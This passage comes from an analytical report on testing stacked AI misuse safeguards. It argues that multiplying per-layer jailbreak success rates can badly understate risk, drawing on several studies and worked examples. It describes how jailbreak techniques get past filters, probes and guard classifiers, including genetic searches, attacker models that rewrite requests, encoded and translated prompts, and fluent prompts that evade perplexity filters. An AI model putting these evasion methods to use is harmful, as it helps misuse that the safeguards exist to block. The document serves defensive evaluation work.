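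Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times with independent random seeds, which gives 300 attempts for each configuration. For the first quantity, they compared which goals the attacks achieved past each layer. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also tend to succeed on the same goals, so they used the agreement between such runs as a baseline. The agreement between two layers has to exceed that baseline before the shared failures can be attributed to the pairing. For the second quantity, they took the 800 final prompts from one set of runs, 100 from each of eight searches, and tested each prompt against every layer and the unprotected model. For the third, they attacked the full stack, a six-layer version without the guard classifier and, on Vicuna, four pairs of layers. On both models, attacks breached the six-layer stack more often than the intersection estimate predicted.

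A language model with a scoring rubric graded which responses counted as breaches. It took no part in the searches. When it graded the same response twice, its verdict changed 4.7 per cent of the time, so Alotaibi and Ahmed had it grade each response five times and took the majority. It refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 responses in the main run on Vicuna. A second grader from another developer judged those and found 167 breaches. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers.

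One of the authors also labelled 618 responses, deliberately chosen to favour difficult cases, without seeing the graders' verdicts. The author found 494 breaches and the graders 402, so the automated labels probably understate the attacks' success. Using the human labels where they exist raises the measured success rate by at most 6 percentage points for any layer. That error is too small to affect the distinction between a layer that stops nearly everything and one that stops almost nothing, but it makes comparisons among the weaker layers less reliable.

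The target models are a larger limitation. Both date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so they are much smaller and less capable than the models that leading developers now protect with such stacks. The guard classifier was larger than the models it guarded, which would be very expensive to copy for a frontier model. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected main target on purpose, because nobody can measure how failures overlap if a layer never fails. They tested only single-message attacks, and they claim nothing about frontier models or proprietary stacks. Their breach rates and the size of the gap between the estimates and the assembled stack therefore can't be carried over to a current product. But a rule for combining per-layer results is supposed to hold in general, so one stack that breaks it shows that the rule is unsafe to rely on without checking.

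### Costs of testing the whole stack

The most practical objection to this view is that end-to-end testing takes too much work, but it adds relatively little to the search. In the genetic search, one configuration required about 720 × 100 × 3, or 216,000, candidate prompts. Testing seven layers separately takes seven times that number, and attacking the assembled stack adds one more configuration (author's own working). Each candidate takes more work to check when it has to go through every layer, and the guard classifier was already too demanding to run on every candidate. The number of possible stacks is a bigger problem. Seven layers can form 127 combinations before counting different orders, and Alotaibi and Ahmed treat a different order as a different system. A developer can avoid most of this work by testing only the configurations it deploys.

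Some safeguards are hard to test together with the rest. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose stack includes refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, and bans for accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. Constant bans would interrupt the red team, the people paid to attack the safeguards, and make the results erratic. So the red team attacks the other safeguards together, and the test adds a time penalty whenever a member would have been banned. The size of the penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The result is a curve that relates the hours an attacker spends to the number of harmful requests fulfilled.

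Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours of searching, triggers six bans and spends 5 hours on each new account. The estimate is 40 + (6 × 5) = 70 hours. If each ban makes the next account harder to open, the estimate is too low, which is the safer error because it understates the protection. If the attacker can buy accounts in bulk, the estimate is too high (author's own working).

This is still a composition estimate, but it requires much less of the evidence than the product rule does. An attacker might defeat the refusal training and the classifiers with the same prompt, and the red team tests those two together. The part tested separately adds a delay, and the developer can check its length directly.

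The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, contributed to this work and summarises it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The institute says that evaluating all safeguards at once is often difficult in practice, and recommends testing components separately and then combining the results. This conflicts with Alotaibi and Ahmed less than it seems to, because the worked example separates only the safeguards that would disrupt a joint test. The compromise is sensible as long as the developer can justify how they include the separate results in the total.

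Another objection is that the results go out of date. The developer in the example retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safeguards, so a test of the assembled stack may describe a system that has changed by the next day. Clymer and colleagues respond by making the testing continuous. The red team keeps attacking after release, and the developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. The developer must fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses a set threshold, and the example allows one month for this.

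Per-layer figures also go out of date. Retraining one layer changes its failure rate and may change its overlap with every other layer. Relying on separate figures saves a developer work only if the rest of the stack behaves as before, and the direct way to check that is to attack the whole stack.

### No breach in 300 attempts

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the seven-layer stack around Llama-2, none of their 300 attempts succeeded. They report that they found no successful attack within the search budget, and decline to call this a measured rate of zero.

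If the stack's attack success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no breach in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent, so if 300 attempts produce no breach, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 1 per cent. At that limit, an attacker making 300 more attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one breach (author's own working).

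The attempts were probably not independent, since there were three at each goal. If all three attempts at a goal always ended the same way, the test would contain only 100 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 3 per cent (author's own working).

A result of zero also means less if the attack is weak. The same search breached the unprotected Llama-2 in only 14.7 per cent of 300 attempts, so the stack faced perhaps 44 attempts that would have succeeded without it. Even if it stopped all 44, it could still let through up to about 6.6 per cent of attacks that work on the unprotected model (author's own working). The middle-layer probe has a similar problem. On Llama-2, the search found no prompt that evaded it for 48 of the 100 goals, but the search had breached the unprotected model on only one of those 48. Most of the probe's apparent successes were against attempts that would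 have failed anyway.

Confirming a very low failure rate by direct testing takes many attempts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a stack fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a breach. If two layers each withstand 300 attempts, the upper limit on each layer's failure rate is about 1 per cent, and multiplying these limits gives one in 10,000 after only 600 attempts. Needing a fiftieth of the attempts is a strong practical reason to multiply, but the result is valid only if the layers fail independently (author's own working).

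None of these limits covers an attack that the tester didn't try. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard classifier did much worse against the second attack than against the first. This problem affects the per-layer figures just as much, so it gives no reason to prefer a composition estimate. But an end-to-end figure can also be optimistic, meaning lower than the real risk. Finding an attack that gets past seven layers at once is harder than finding one that gets past a single layer, and the tester's search may fail where a more skilled attacker would succeed. The end-to-end result therefore needs to be reported with the attack used, its budget and its success rate against the unprotected model.

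### What developers and evaluators report

The AI Security Institute's official guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, accepts red-team results on "either all safeguards combined or individual components" as evidence of how well safeguards work. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards they plan to use and document how well they work. It also recommends that developers then combine all their evidence into a justification, have third parties gather or assess some of it, and test again regularly. The published summary gives no rule for combining results on individual components, so a developer could follow it without ever attacking the complete stack.

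In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research institute GovAI recommends assessing each major deployment configuration separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. The paper finds that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It also sketches a way to combine results for the different parts into overall "safeguard levels". If those results came from separate tests, the overall level would face the same objection as any other composition estimate.

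The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, makes no claim in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) about which combination of safeguards would be ideal, because measuring their resilience to various and novel attacks is still an active area of research.

Developers have published very different amounts of evidence. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, OpenAI and Anthropic described safeguard plans centred on classifiers and gave decent evidence that these were robust, though not a complete safety case. The blogger found almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report. This is one commentator's judgement of reports on models that were recent at the time, and it doesn't establish whether the published results describe a classifier alone or the full stack that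 users face.

Clymer and colleagues describe existing evaluations of misuse safeguards as a patchwork that is often hard to connect to real decisions. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the many conference papers on red-teaming do not, taken together, prioritise the right questions. They want more testing against clear product safety specifications, with the safety of the whole system as the aim.

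Even end-to-end figures would be hard to compare at present. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies, examined the public evidence on ten models, and found no single safety protocol that developers apply consistently. Organisations assume different attackers, allow different numbers of attempts, use different graders and report results in different ways. A reader who takes two layers' failure rates from different reports will therefore often be combining figures for different attacks.

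## Whether figures from different attacks can be combined

A combined figure for a stack of safeguards can be badly wrong if the layers were tested against different attacks, even if each layer's figure is accurate and the layers fail independently.

### Two layers and three attacks

Suppose layer A stops nearly all attempts at attack X and no other attacks, and layer B does the same for attack Y. A third attack, Z, gets past both. The table gives the share of attempts that end in a breach, where e is a small number (author's own working).

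| Attack | Layer A alone | Layer B alone | Stack of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | e | 1 | e |
| Y | 1 | e | e |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's developer tests it under X and reports a rate of e, and B's developer tests it under Y and also reports e. Both figures are correct. The product rule gives e² for the stack, but every attack in the table succeeds more often than that. X succeeds at rate e because B lets all of X through, so the attacker only has to beat A. Y also succeeds at rate e, and Z always succeeds.

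If e is 0.01, the product is 0.0001, but X and Y succeed 100 times as often as that, and Z succeeds 10,000 times as often. The gap widens as the reported figures improve. If e is 0.001, Z succeeds a million times as often as the product predicts. Multiplying the estimate by a fixed safety factor doesn't solve this, because the result is still too low when e is small enough.

The error comes from combining A's figure from the row for X with B's figure from the row for Y. Correlation between A's and B's failures does not contribute to it, because the product rule gives exactly the right answer within each row: e × 1 for X, 1 × e for Y and 1 × 1 for Z. By the chain rule, the stack's rate under X is A's rate under X times B's rate on the X attempts that got past A. B's rate on those attempts is 1, and no test of B under Y can reveal that.

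Another composition estimate, the minimum rule, takes the lowest per-layer figure instead of multiplying, but it is not much safer. Here it gives 0.01, which is right for X and Y only because the two reported figures are equal. If B's rate under Y were 0.05, the minimum rule would still give 0.01, but Y would succeed 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who has to choose between X and Y can't do better than the higher of the two figures, since X does no better against the stack than against A alone, and Y no better than against B alone. That limit no longer holds if the attacker can use Z, which neither developer tested. Their reports are equally consistent with a stack that stops every attack 99 per cent of the time and one that some attack always beats (author's own working).

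Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that estimates built from figures for different attacks "can be optimistic without any bound that we can state". An earlier version of that work, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), made the stronger claim that no bound exists. The table supports the stronger claim for layers in general. A particular stack has a trivial limit because the real risk can't exceed 1, so an estimate of 0.0001 can be at most 10,000 times too low.

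Two of the layers that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the middle-layer probe, come close to the pattern of Attack Z. The table gives the share of prompts that each layer let through, whether or not the model then gave a harmful response.

| Attack | Likelihood filter admits | Middle-layer probe admits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a fixed suffix | 0% | 78% |
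| Harmful request sent unchanged | 100% | 11% |
| Fluent prompts from the genetic search | 100% | 100% |

If the filter's developer reports the result for the suffix and the probe's developer reports the result for unchanged requests, the product of the two figures is zero. But the fluent prompts, which read like ordinary sentences, get past both layers, even though the searches behind the table's last row targeted each layer separately. Of the 800 final prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested against every layer, the filter blocked none and the probe blocked 30.

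### Two attack families against the same layers

The rates of actual breaches have the same problem. The table shows how two of the layers performed on Vicuna against the two families of attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed used. Each figure is based on 300 attempts.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Attacker language model |
|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
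| None | 74% | 22% |

Multiplying each layer's lower figure gives 0.03 × 0.07, or 0.0021. If both figures come from the genetic search, the product is 0.0225, and if both come from the attacker language model, it is 0.0133. Mixing the attack families makes the estimate 6 to 11 times lower (author's own working). The two higher products still hold only if the layers fail independently, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack this pair as an assembled stack, so nobody knows how close either product is to the true figure. But 0.0021 doesn't describe any attacker, because it combines the genetic search against the guard with the language model against the priming prompt, and a single prompt has to get past both layers.

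The product of 0.0021 combines the guard's result against an attack that it usually detects with the priming prompt's result against a weak search. The genetic search recombines framing sentences from a fixed pool, and the guard usually flags the result as an attempted jailbreak. The attacker language model rewrites the request itself until the guard classifies it as harmless. Of the 300 attempts, 55 got past the guard only with the language model and 6 only with the genetic search, even though the language model had the smaller search budget. The priming prompt's 7 per cent is less impressive than it seems, because this small search breached even the unprotected model only 22 per cent of the time.

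The guard's 19 per cent is also close to the unprotected model's 22 per cent. This comparison somewhat understates the guard's protection, because the search against it had a head start. Even so, a developer who had seen only the genetic search's results would believe the guard removes nearly all of the risk.

The error is most extreme for the likelihood filter. With the filter in place, the suffix attack never succeeded, but the genetic search succeeded 72 per cent of the time. Multiplying the suffix attack's zero into a product gives the whole stack an estimated residual risk of zero, even if every other layer admits everything. That estimate is wrong even for unsophisticated attackers, because harmful requests sent without any suffix succeeded 7 per cent of the time, with or without the filter.

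The contrast arises because the filter scores each prompt by how improbable its text is and blocks any that score above a threshold. In the earlier version of the experiment, Alotaibi and colleagues set the threshold at 4.85. Prompts with an optimised suffix scored 13.56 on average and fluent attack prompts scored 4.47. The filter catches the suffix because it looks like gibberish, but cannot distinguish a fluent harmful prompt from other fluent text.

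Replacing the zero with a statistical upper limit doesn't correct the estimate. If none of 100 different goals is breached, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3 per cent, and the filter's rate under the genetic search is still 24 times that (author's own working). The limit accounts only for chance in a test of the suffix attack, so it doesn't bound the breach rate under another attack.

No single attack is the hardest for every layer, either. In the earlier experiment, an adapted suffix attack breached the perturbation aggregator 2 per cent of the time, while the fluent search breached it 54 per cent of the time. Against the token-anomaly statistic, the suffix attack did better, succeeding 42 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent for the fluent search. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing one tough attack and assuming that others would do worse.

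### Different attempts, graders and goals

Two figures can describe different events even if both developers name the same attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a reported attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the harmful goals, the attacker's resources and knowledge, the criterion for success, and how the test combines several attempts at a goal into one result. They consider two rates comparable if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately.

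A tester can compare two layers fairly using separate samples of attempts from the same attack. Multiplying the layers' failure rates requires more, because the product is supposed to show how often both layers fail on the *same* attempt. A tester can't work that out from separate samples without an assumption about how the failures overlap.

#### Attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89 per cent of goals and an established one on 31 per cent. The new attack generated 392 responses for each goal and kept the most promising, while the established attack generated only one. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98 per cent of the time, so the higher rate doesn't show that the new attack is better.

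Luo and Han (2026) measured this effect in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They sent 100 harmful requests unchanged to several models and counted a goal as reached if any attempt at it succeeded.

| Attempts per goal | Vicuna | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 9% |

Lohn's formula for independent attempts could in principle convert a success rate measured over one number of attempts into the rate for another. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that, by this formula, a 1 per cent chance per attempt becomes about 60 per cent over 90 attempts. They add that the formula may not hold when goals differ in difficulty. For Claude Sonnet 4, the formula converts a 5 per cent success rate at five attempts into 56 per cent at 80 attempts (author's own working), but Luo and Han measured 9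 per cent, probably because a few goals account for most of the successes. A developer who wants to know a layer's rate over 80 attempts therefore has to measure it directly rather than calculate it from a test with fewer attempts.

If two layers each fail on 1 per cent of attempts, a developer who makes one attempt per goal against the first will report 1 per cent, while a developer who makes 90 attempts per goal against the second will report 60 per cent. The product of these figures is 0.6 per cent. An attacker who makes 90 attempts against the stack succeeds 0.9 per cent of the time if the layers fail independently, but 60 per cent of the time if they fail on the same attempts. The minimum rule would have covered both cases with matched budgets, but here it gives 1 per cent (author's own working).

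An attack's name doesn't specify its settings either. In PAIR, a language model revises a prompt over several rounds in response to the target's replies, and PAIR's designers supplied three templates for the attacker's instructions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran all three against the model Mistral-7B with one, two and three rounds. The success rate ranged from 17 to 69 per cent. Two developers with identical layers could therefore both report results "under PAIR" that differ by a factor of four.

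Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing their settings. At first, an attack that rephrases the request had a success rate of 64 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for one that hides it in a nested science-fiction story. They then cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one and gave the story attack five responses instead of one. The rephrasing attack's success rate fell to 16 per cent, and the story attack's rose to 66 per cent. The change altered both the number of responses and the way the rephrasing attack searched, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

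#### Graders

The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models and graded the responses in three ways. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. Its success rate was 96.0 per cent under a keyword check, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7 per cent when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

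A grader that is strict on one attack may be lenient on another. A third grader, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack 62.7 per cent, far above the language model's figure. It gave the science-fiction attack zero, compared with 37.3 per cent from the language model. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate their graders against independent labels, so the results show that the graders disagree but not which one is right.

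Multiplying figures from different attacks can give a combined risk of zero for safeguards that block nothing (author's own working). Nguyen and colleagues tested the models without any added safeguards, so two layers that blocked nothing would have shown the same rates. One layer's developer could truthfully report 2.7 per cent under the translation attack with the language-model grader, and the other's could report zero under the science-fiction attack with the classifier.

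Grading errors also build up when someone multiplies the figures. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success rate is α, the observed rate averages

(share of breaches recognised × α) + (share of non-breaches wrongly flagged × (1 − α)).

In one example, two systems have the same true rate of 50 per cent, and the grader is right 80 per cent of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of error on each, so the observed rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

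If a grader recognises 70 per cent of breaches and raises no false alarms, each layer's measured failure rate is 30 per cent too low. The product of two such rates is about half the product of the true rates, and the product of four is about a quarter. The failure rate measured by attacking the assembled stack, with the same grader, would be only 30 per cent too low. False alarms raise the measured rates. If the grader flags 2 per cent of harmless responses, a perfect layer appears to fail 2 per cent of the time (author's own working).

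#### Success and goals

Developers also differ in what they count. An attack on a filter can count as successful when the prompt gets through, or only when the model then gives a harmful response. The model's own refusals lower the rate of harmful responses, so multiplying several such rates counts those refusals once for every layer. On unchanged harmful requests to Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic blocked nothing, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a breach rate of 7 per cent with either layer alone and with neither. Multiplying the two layers' rates gives 0.5 per cent, which wrongly implies that together they cut the risk by a factor of 14 (author's own working).

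Measuring layers on different sets of goals can cause the same error as measuring them under different attacks. Suppose that X and Y in the first table are sets of goals, such as fraud and weapons. A layer trained to stop fraud requests and a layer trained to stop weapons requests each look excellent on their own set, but the stack handles each set only as well as the one layer trained for it. Some test sets also contain harmless requests. In one published set of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

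Block rates can also depend on the target model, at least for layers that read its activations. The middle-layer probe blocked none of the fluent attack prompts on Vicuna and 49 per cent of them on Llama-2. The guard and the two filters that inspect only the text each had the same block rate on both models.

In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in method changed the quantity being estimated. They also did not treat a high attack success rate as strong evidence when the number of attempts or the grader was unclear. Multiplying published figures requires at least the same caution.

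### What restores a ceiling

The lowest per-layer breach rate is an upper limit on the stack's breach rate if every layer faces the same attempts and no layer changes what another receives. An attempt that breaches the stack must then breach every layer, so breaches of the stack can't be more frequent than breaches of any one layer. The layers don't have to fail independently, but the goals, number of attempts, target model and grader must match across the measurements.

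The "same attempts" condition is hard to meet with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker optimises against the particular defence, because a search against the guard alone produces different prompts from a search against the full stack, even if both use the same method. The guard's figure covers the search against the stack only if no prompt from that search could do better against the guard than those already counted.

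A developer can meet this condition in principle by reporting, for each layer, the highest success rate that any attack in a stated class can achieve. Any attack in the class succeeds against the whole stack at most as often as it succeeds against layer A, and therefore at most at A's reported rate. The same holds for every other layer, so the lowest reported rate is a ceiling on the stack's rate under any attack in the class (author's own working).

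In the first table, a class that contains only X gives a ceiling of e, from layer A. Adding Y raises both layers' worst-case figures to 1, so the ceiling rises to 1. This ceiling is correct but higher than necessary, since neither X nor Y succeeds more often than e. Anyone who knows every entry in the table can get a lower ceiling by taking each attack's lowest figure across the layers, then the highest of those. This gives e for a class containing X and Y, and 1 once the class includes Z (author's own working).

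The measurements by Alotaibi and Ahmed show how much a ceiling can change. Five of their seven layers block or admit a prompt or response without changing it. The table gives the breach rates of those five layers on Vicuna.

| Attack | Likelihood filter | Token-anomaly statistic | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe | Guard classifier | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 72% | 74% | 75% | 73% | 3% | 3% |
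| Attacker language model | 24% | 24% | 21% | 21% | 19% | 19% |

If the class of attacks includes only the genetic search, the upper limit on the breach rate for a stack of these layers is the guard's 3 per cent. Adding the attacker language model raises that limit to 19 per cent, although the layers are the same. Both figures are provisional because each search had a limited budget, and a longer search might have found more breaches. They also assume that the attacker uses only one family of attack. An attacker who tried both would have breached the guard on 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21 per cent (author's own working).

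That last difference can be much larger. Maple and colleagues compare the share of goals that the best single version of an attack reaches with the share that at least one version reaches, which they call union coverage.

| Attack and target model | Versions tested | Best single version | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 93% |
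| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% |

Bijection learning teaches the target model a secret code through examples and then sends the harmful request in that code. On Mistral-7B, its 36 versions succeeded 16 per cent of the time on average, but at least one version succeeded on every goal. Some of this gain may come from making 36 attempts rather than from the differences between versions, though an attacker benefits either way.

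Maple and colleagues tested models without added layers, but the same reasoning applies to a layer. If the attacker can choose a different attack for each goal, a worst-case figure must include every goal that any attack in the class reaches. Reporting only the best single attack would give a ceiling of 81 per cent in a case where the attacker reaches every goal.

It is harder to choose a class of attacks that includes the one someone will eventually use. Many published defences had attack success rates near zero in their first reported tests but later failed under stronger attacks designed to beat them. Unless a layer relies on secret random draws by the defender, a developer usually has no proof that covers untried attacks. Without such a proof, the ceiling is valid only for the named attacks and budgets.

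### Testing every layer under every attack

A developer can get a ceiling of this kind by testing every layer under every attack, with the same target, goals, attempts and grader throughout. The results form a grid with a row for each attack and a column for each layer, like the table of five layers above. If the layers don't alter each other, the lowest figure in a row is a ceiling on that attack's success against the whole stack. The highest of these row ceilings is the ceiling for an attacker who has to choose one of the attacks.

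Researchers have already built large grids. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak guardrails, tests many guardrails under nine attacks. A language model scores each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. Six of the attacks use the same 100 harmful instructions, but the other three use between 315 and 1,000 prompts from other collections, so comparing guardrails within one attack is safer than comparing attacks with each other. The row limit requires only comparisons within one attack.

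Luo and Han control the conditions more closely. They compare 19 attacks and 15 defences on 100 goals, with one grader. Each group of similar attacks has a fixed number of queries per goal, from 5 to 80, and an attack with more variants gets fewer tries per variant. A goal counts as reached if any variant succeeds on any try. They then test selected defences, and combinations of them, against five representative attacks with the same query budgets. The first comparison helps them choose which combinations to test, and because they test these directly, they don't have to estimate the combined protection from separate figures.

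Their summary measure is less suitable for setting a ceiling. It averages the percentage by which a defence reduces each attack's success, and *SoK* also reports an average across attacks. A defence that stops four attacks completely and has no effect on a fifth has an average reduction of 80 per cent, but an attacker who knows this will use the fifth (author's own working).

Choosing representative attacks carries a similar risk. Luo and Han selected theirs by how well they worked on models without added defences. They left out a group of prompts that assign the model a persona, because these did worse than unchanged requests on the more advanced models. This is a reasonable way to save work, but it can exclude attacks that work well against a safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the attacker language model was much weaker than the genetic search against the unprotected model but much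 stronger against the guard classifier.

Adding rows for more attacks doesn't help much if the attacks all come from the same family. The 800 prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran past every layer all came from eight genetic searches, and the guard's breach rate was between 0 and 3 per cent for each search. Nothing in those eight rows would have led a reader to expect the 19 per cent that the attacker language model achieved.

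Reusing saved prompts takes little compute. The eight searches tried about 576,000 candidate prompts, while running the 800 final prompts through all seven layers and the unprotected model took 6,400 runs, or about 1 per cent as many (author's own working). A developer who has already searched against each layer can therefore fill most of a grid with few extra runs. But the saved prompts don't replace a new search against each layer with every family, because a prompt made to beat one layer may fail against another layer that a new search would have beaten.

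Some entries will still be missing, especially when the figures come from different organisations. The safe value for a missing entry is 1, which assumes that the layer admits everything. If the only known figures are 0.01 for A under X and 0.05 for B under Y, filling the gaps with 1 gives row limits of 0.01 for X and 0.05 for Y. The ceiling for an attacker who must choose between X and Y is therefore 0.05, whereas the product rule would give 0.0005. If nobody has tested an attack on any layer, all the entries in its row are missing, so its limit is 1 (author's own working).

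## Whether the layers fail on the same inputs

Testing every layer on the same inputs removes the mismatch between attacks, but the product rule can still be wrong if inputs that get past one layer are more likely to get past the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of the errors AI agents make in long tasks, predicts such dependence when two checks use the same inputs, and recommends measuring it. Yang measured it on a fixed set of inputs, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it on prompts from an adaptive attacker.

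### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang tested layers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as running a command on a server. The test set has 1,119 actions from three collections, each labelled as one that a safeguard should block (560), allow (379) or warn about (180). Yang counted misses only among the 560 actions that should be blocked. No attacker adapted to the layers.

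One layer is a set of 174 fixed text patterns from software that Yang described earlier in *AgentTrust* (2026). The other four are judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The table compares two pairs of layers.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Product | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
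| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the separate miss rates gives nearly the right combined miss rate for the rules and Opus, but a rate almost five times too low for the two judges, Opus and Haiku. Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. The rules missed 12 per cent of those 59, about the same as their rate over all 560. Haiku missed 49 per cent of the 59, although it missed only 10.5 per cent overall (author's own working).

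### Counting equivalent layers

Yang turns each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would give the same joint rate if each of them missed at the stack's average rate. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product), then

layer count = ln P / ln g.

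Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 actions, so g is 0.1054 and its logarithm is −2.250. They both missed 29 of these actions, so P is 0.0518 and its logarithm is −2.961. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives 1.32, so the second judge adds about as much protection as a third of an independent layer. The same ratio for the rules and Opus is 2.06, slightly above two because they missed slightly fewer actions together than they would have if their misses were independent.

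A count above one doesn't always mean that the second layer helps. If one layer misses 1 per cent of inputs, another misses 50 per cent, and the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one does, the weaker layer adds nothing. The count is still 1.74, because g is 0.0707 (author's own working). Yang therefore reports each count beside its floor, the value it would take if the layers' misses overlapped completely. The floor is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so both counts can be taken roughly at face value.

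The count also doesn't measure how strong the layers are. On one of the three collections, which covers cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions because few of their patterns apply there. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions the other layer misses.

### Referrals to a human

The judges and the rules could also return "review", which refers the action to a human. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other layers each referred between 2 and 17. Yang scored every result twice, counting referrals first as catches and then as misses. The figures above count them as catches. Counting them as misses changed five conclusions, all of which had favoured GPT-5.5.

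| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules with a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions that GPT-5.5 adds to what the three Claude judges catch | 21 | 13 |
| Layer counts of its pairs with the other judges | 1.40, 1.40, 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34, 1.44 |

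Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are better described as large changes in size. The problem is clearest in the miss rate, where GPT-5.5 looks far more accurate than the other judges if referrals count as catches, but only slightly better than Opus, at 10.9 per cent, if they count as misses (author's own working).

The right score depends on the human reviewers, about whom Yang had no data. If reviewers approved a fifth of the dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 referred to them, its miss rate would be about 3.1 per cent. If nobody reads the referrals and the actions go ahead, it is 9.8 per cent (author's own working). GPT-5.5's 1.4 per cent assumes that reviewers stop every dangerous action referred to them, so a developer who multiplies it into an estimate for a stack without reviewers overstates the protection.

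### What another layer adds

If referrals count as misses, the four judges together missed 19 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 3.4 per cent. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives 0.03 per cent, about 120 times too low (author's own working). By Yang's measure, the four judges are equivalent to 1.65 layers. Adding the rules leaves only two missed actions, too few to estimate a precise rate.

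The rules were also the better addition to the three Claude judges, which together missed 32 actions. The rules caught 28 of these and GPT-5.5 caught 13, although GPT-5.5 has the lower miss rate on its own. Yang added patterns for cloud systems, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But every set of three judges missed exactly as many actions with the improved rules as with the old ones, because the judges already caught what the new patterns caught. A layer's own miss rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will add to a stack.

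Adding a judge to the rules increases false refusals. In *AgentTrust*, a judge reviewed every action that the rules had not already blocked. On one collection, this cut missed attacks from 6.4 to 0.3 per cent but raised the share of harmless actions wrongly stopped from 2.1 to 4.8 per cent.

The overlap between layers was more stable than their separate miss rates. Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions, some older. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5. It also raised more false alarms on the 379 harmless actions, 76 compared with Sonnet 5's 4. Pairs of judges still counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge still counted as 1.88 to 2.18.

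### Why a near-match does not establish independence

Yang detected no correlation between the rules' misses and those of any judge. This is weak evidence that none exists, because there were so few joint misses. Yang therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any dependence larger than a set limit.

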